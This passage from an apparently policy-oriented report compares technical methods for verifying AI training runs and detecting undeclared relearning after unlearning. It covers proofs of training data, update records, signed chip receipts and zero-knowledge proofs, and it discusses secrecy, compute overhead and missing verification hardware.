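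Checks like these would catch a relearned model that the developer deployed under the certified name. If the weights match, the auditor's original test results would also apply to the model people are using. The checks can't detect a relearned copy that the developer keeps for internal use or gives to someone else under another name. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting weights so that only approved sealed chips can run them, which would help control copies made after certification but not ones that already existed.

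### Secrets, overhead and missing hardware

The table compares what each method could show and how far its development has come.

| Method | Confirms a declared run | Excludes an undeclared relearning run | Reported extra cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data, Choi and colleagues | Yes | No | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Tested on small models |
| Record of every update, Liu and Sharma | Yes | Only on the recorded copy | Up to 19% more time | Tested up to 2 billion parameters |
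| Sampled repetition, Su and colleagues | Yes | No | 14.3% more compute | Tested on ten accelerators |
| Traffic recording, Cankaya and colleagues | Yes, with repetition | No, but may catch weights leaving | Storage under 1% of data-centre cost | Design only |
| Signed receipts, Petrie and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if every accelerator issues them | Not measured | Hardware not built |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Yes | No | 2–10%, estimated | About 36 months away, estimated |
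| Checks on served models | Only that the certified weights are in use | Only if the relearned model is in service under the certified name | Depends on the number of checks | Usable now for open models |

Developers will object that many of these methods expose their secrets, because repeating a run requires the weights, the data and the code. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not keep the data private during a dispute. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the auditor only hashes at first and supplying the originals on a secure cluster during verification. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose repeating parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust. An unlearning run may use text about the subject the regulator wants to keep out of circulation, so a secure facility would be sensible even if the developer had no secrets to protect.

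Hashes can also leak information if they cover very little text, because an auditor could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that putting at least ten tokens in each hash would make such guessing impractical. Their device also splits the light in the outgoing cable, so the developer gets an identical copy of everything the auditor receives.

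Whether the overhead matters depends on which runs need records. For a fine-tuning run of 3 accelerator-hours, a 19% increase is 34 minutes of one accelerator's time, which no developer could reasonably call a burden. If every job on the example cluster used a method with 2% to 10% overhead, the overhead would take 48,000 to 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. A developer would have much better grounds to resist that, but ruling out undeclared runs would require covering every job.

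The lack of suitable hardware is harder to answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years, and longer if countries have to agree on an open design. They use this estimate to argue for their own approach, but that approach relies on recording devices that also need development. Hash chains and repeated fine-tuning runs work on existing accelerators. A regulator could require both for certified models now and ask for receipts from the rest of the cluster once chips can produce them.
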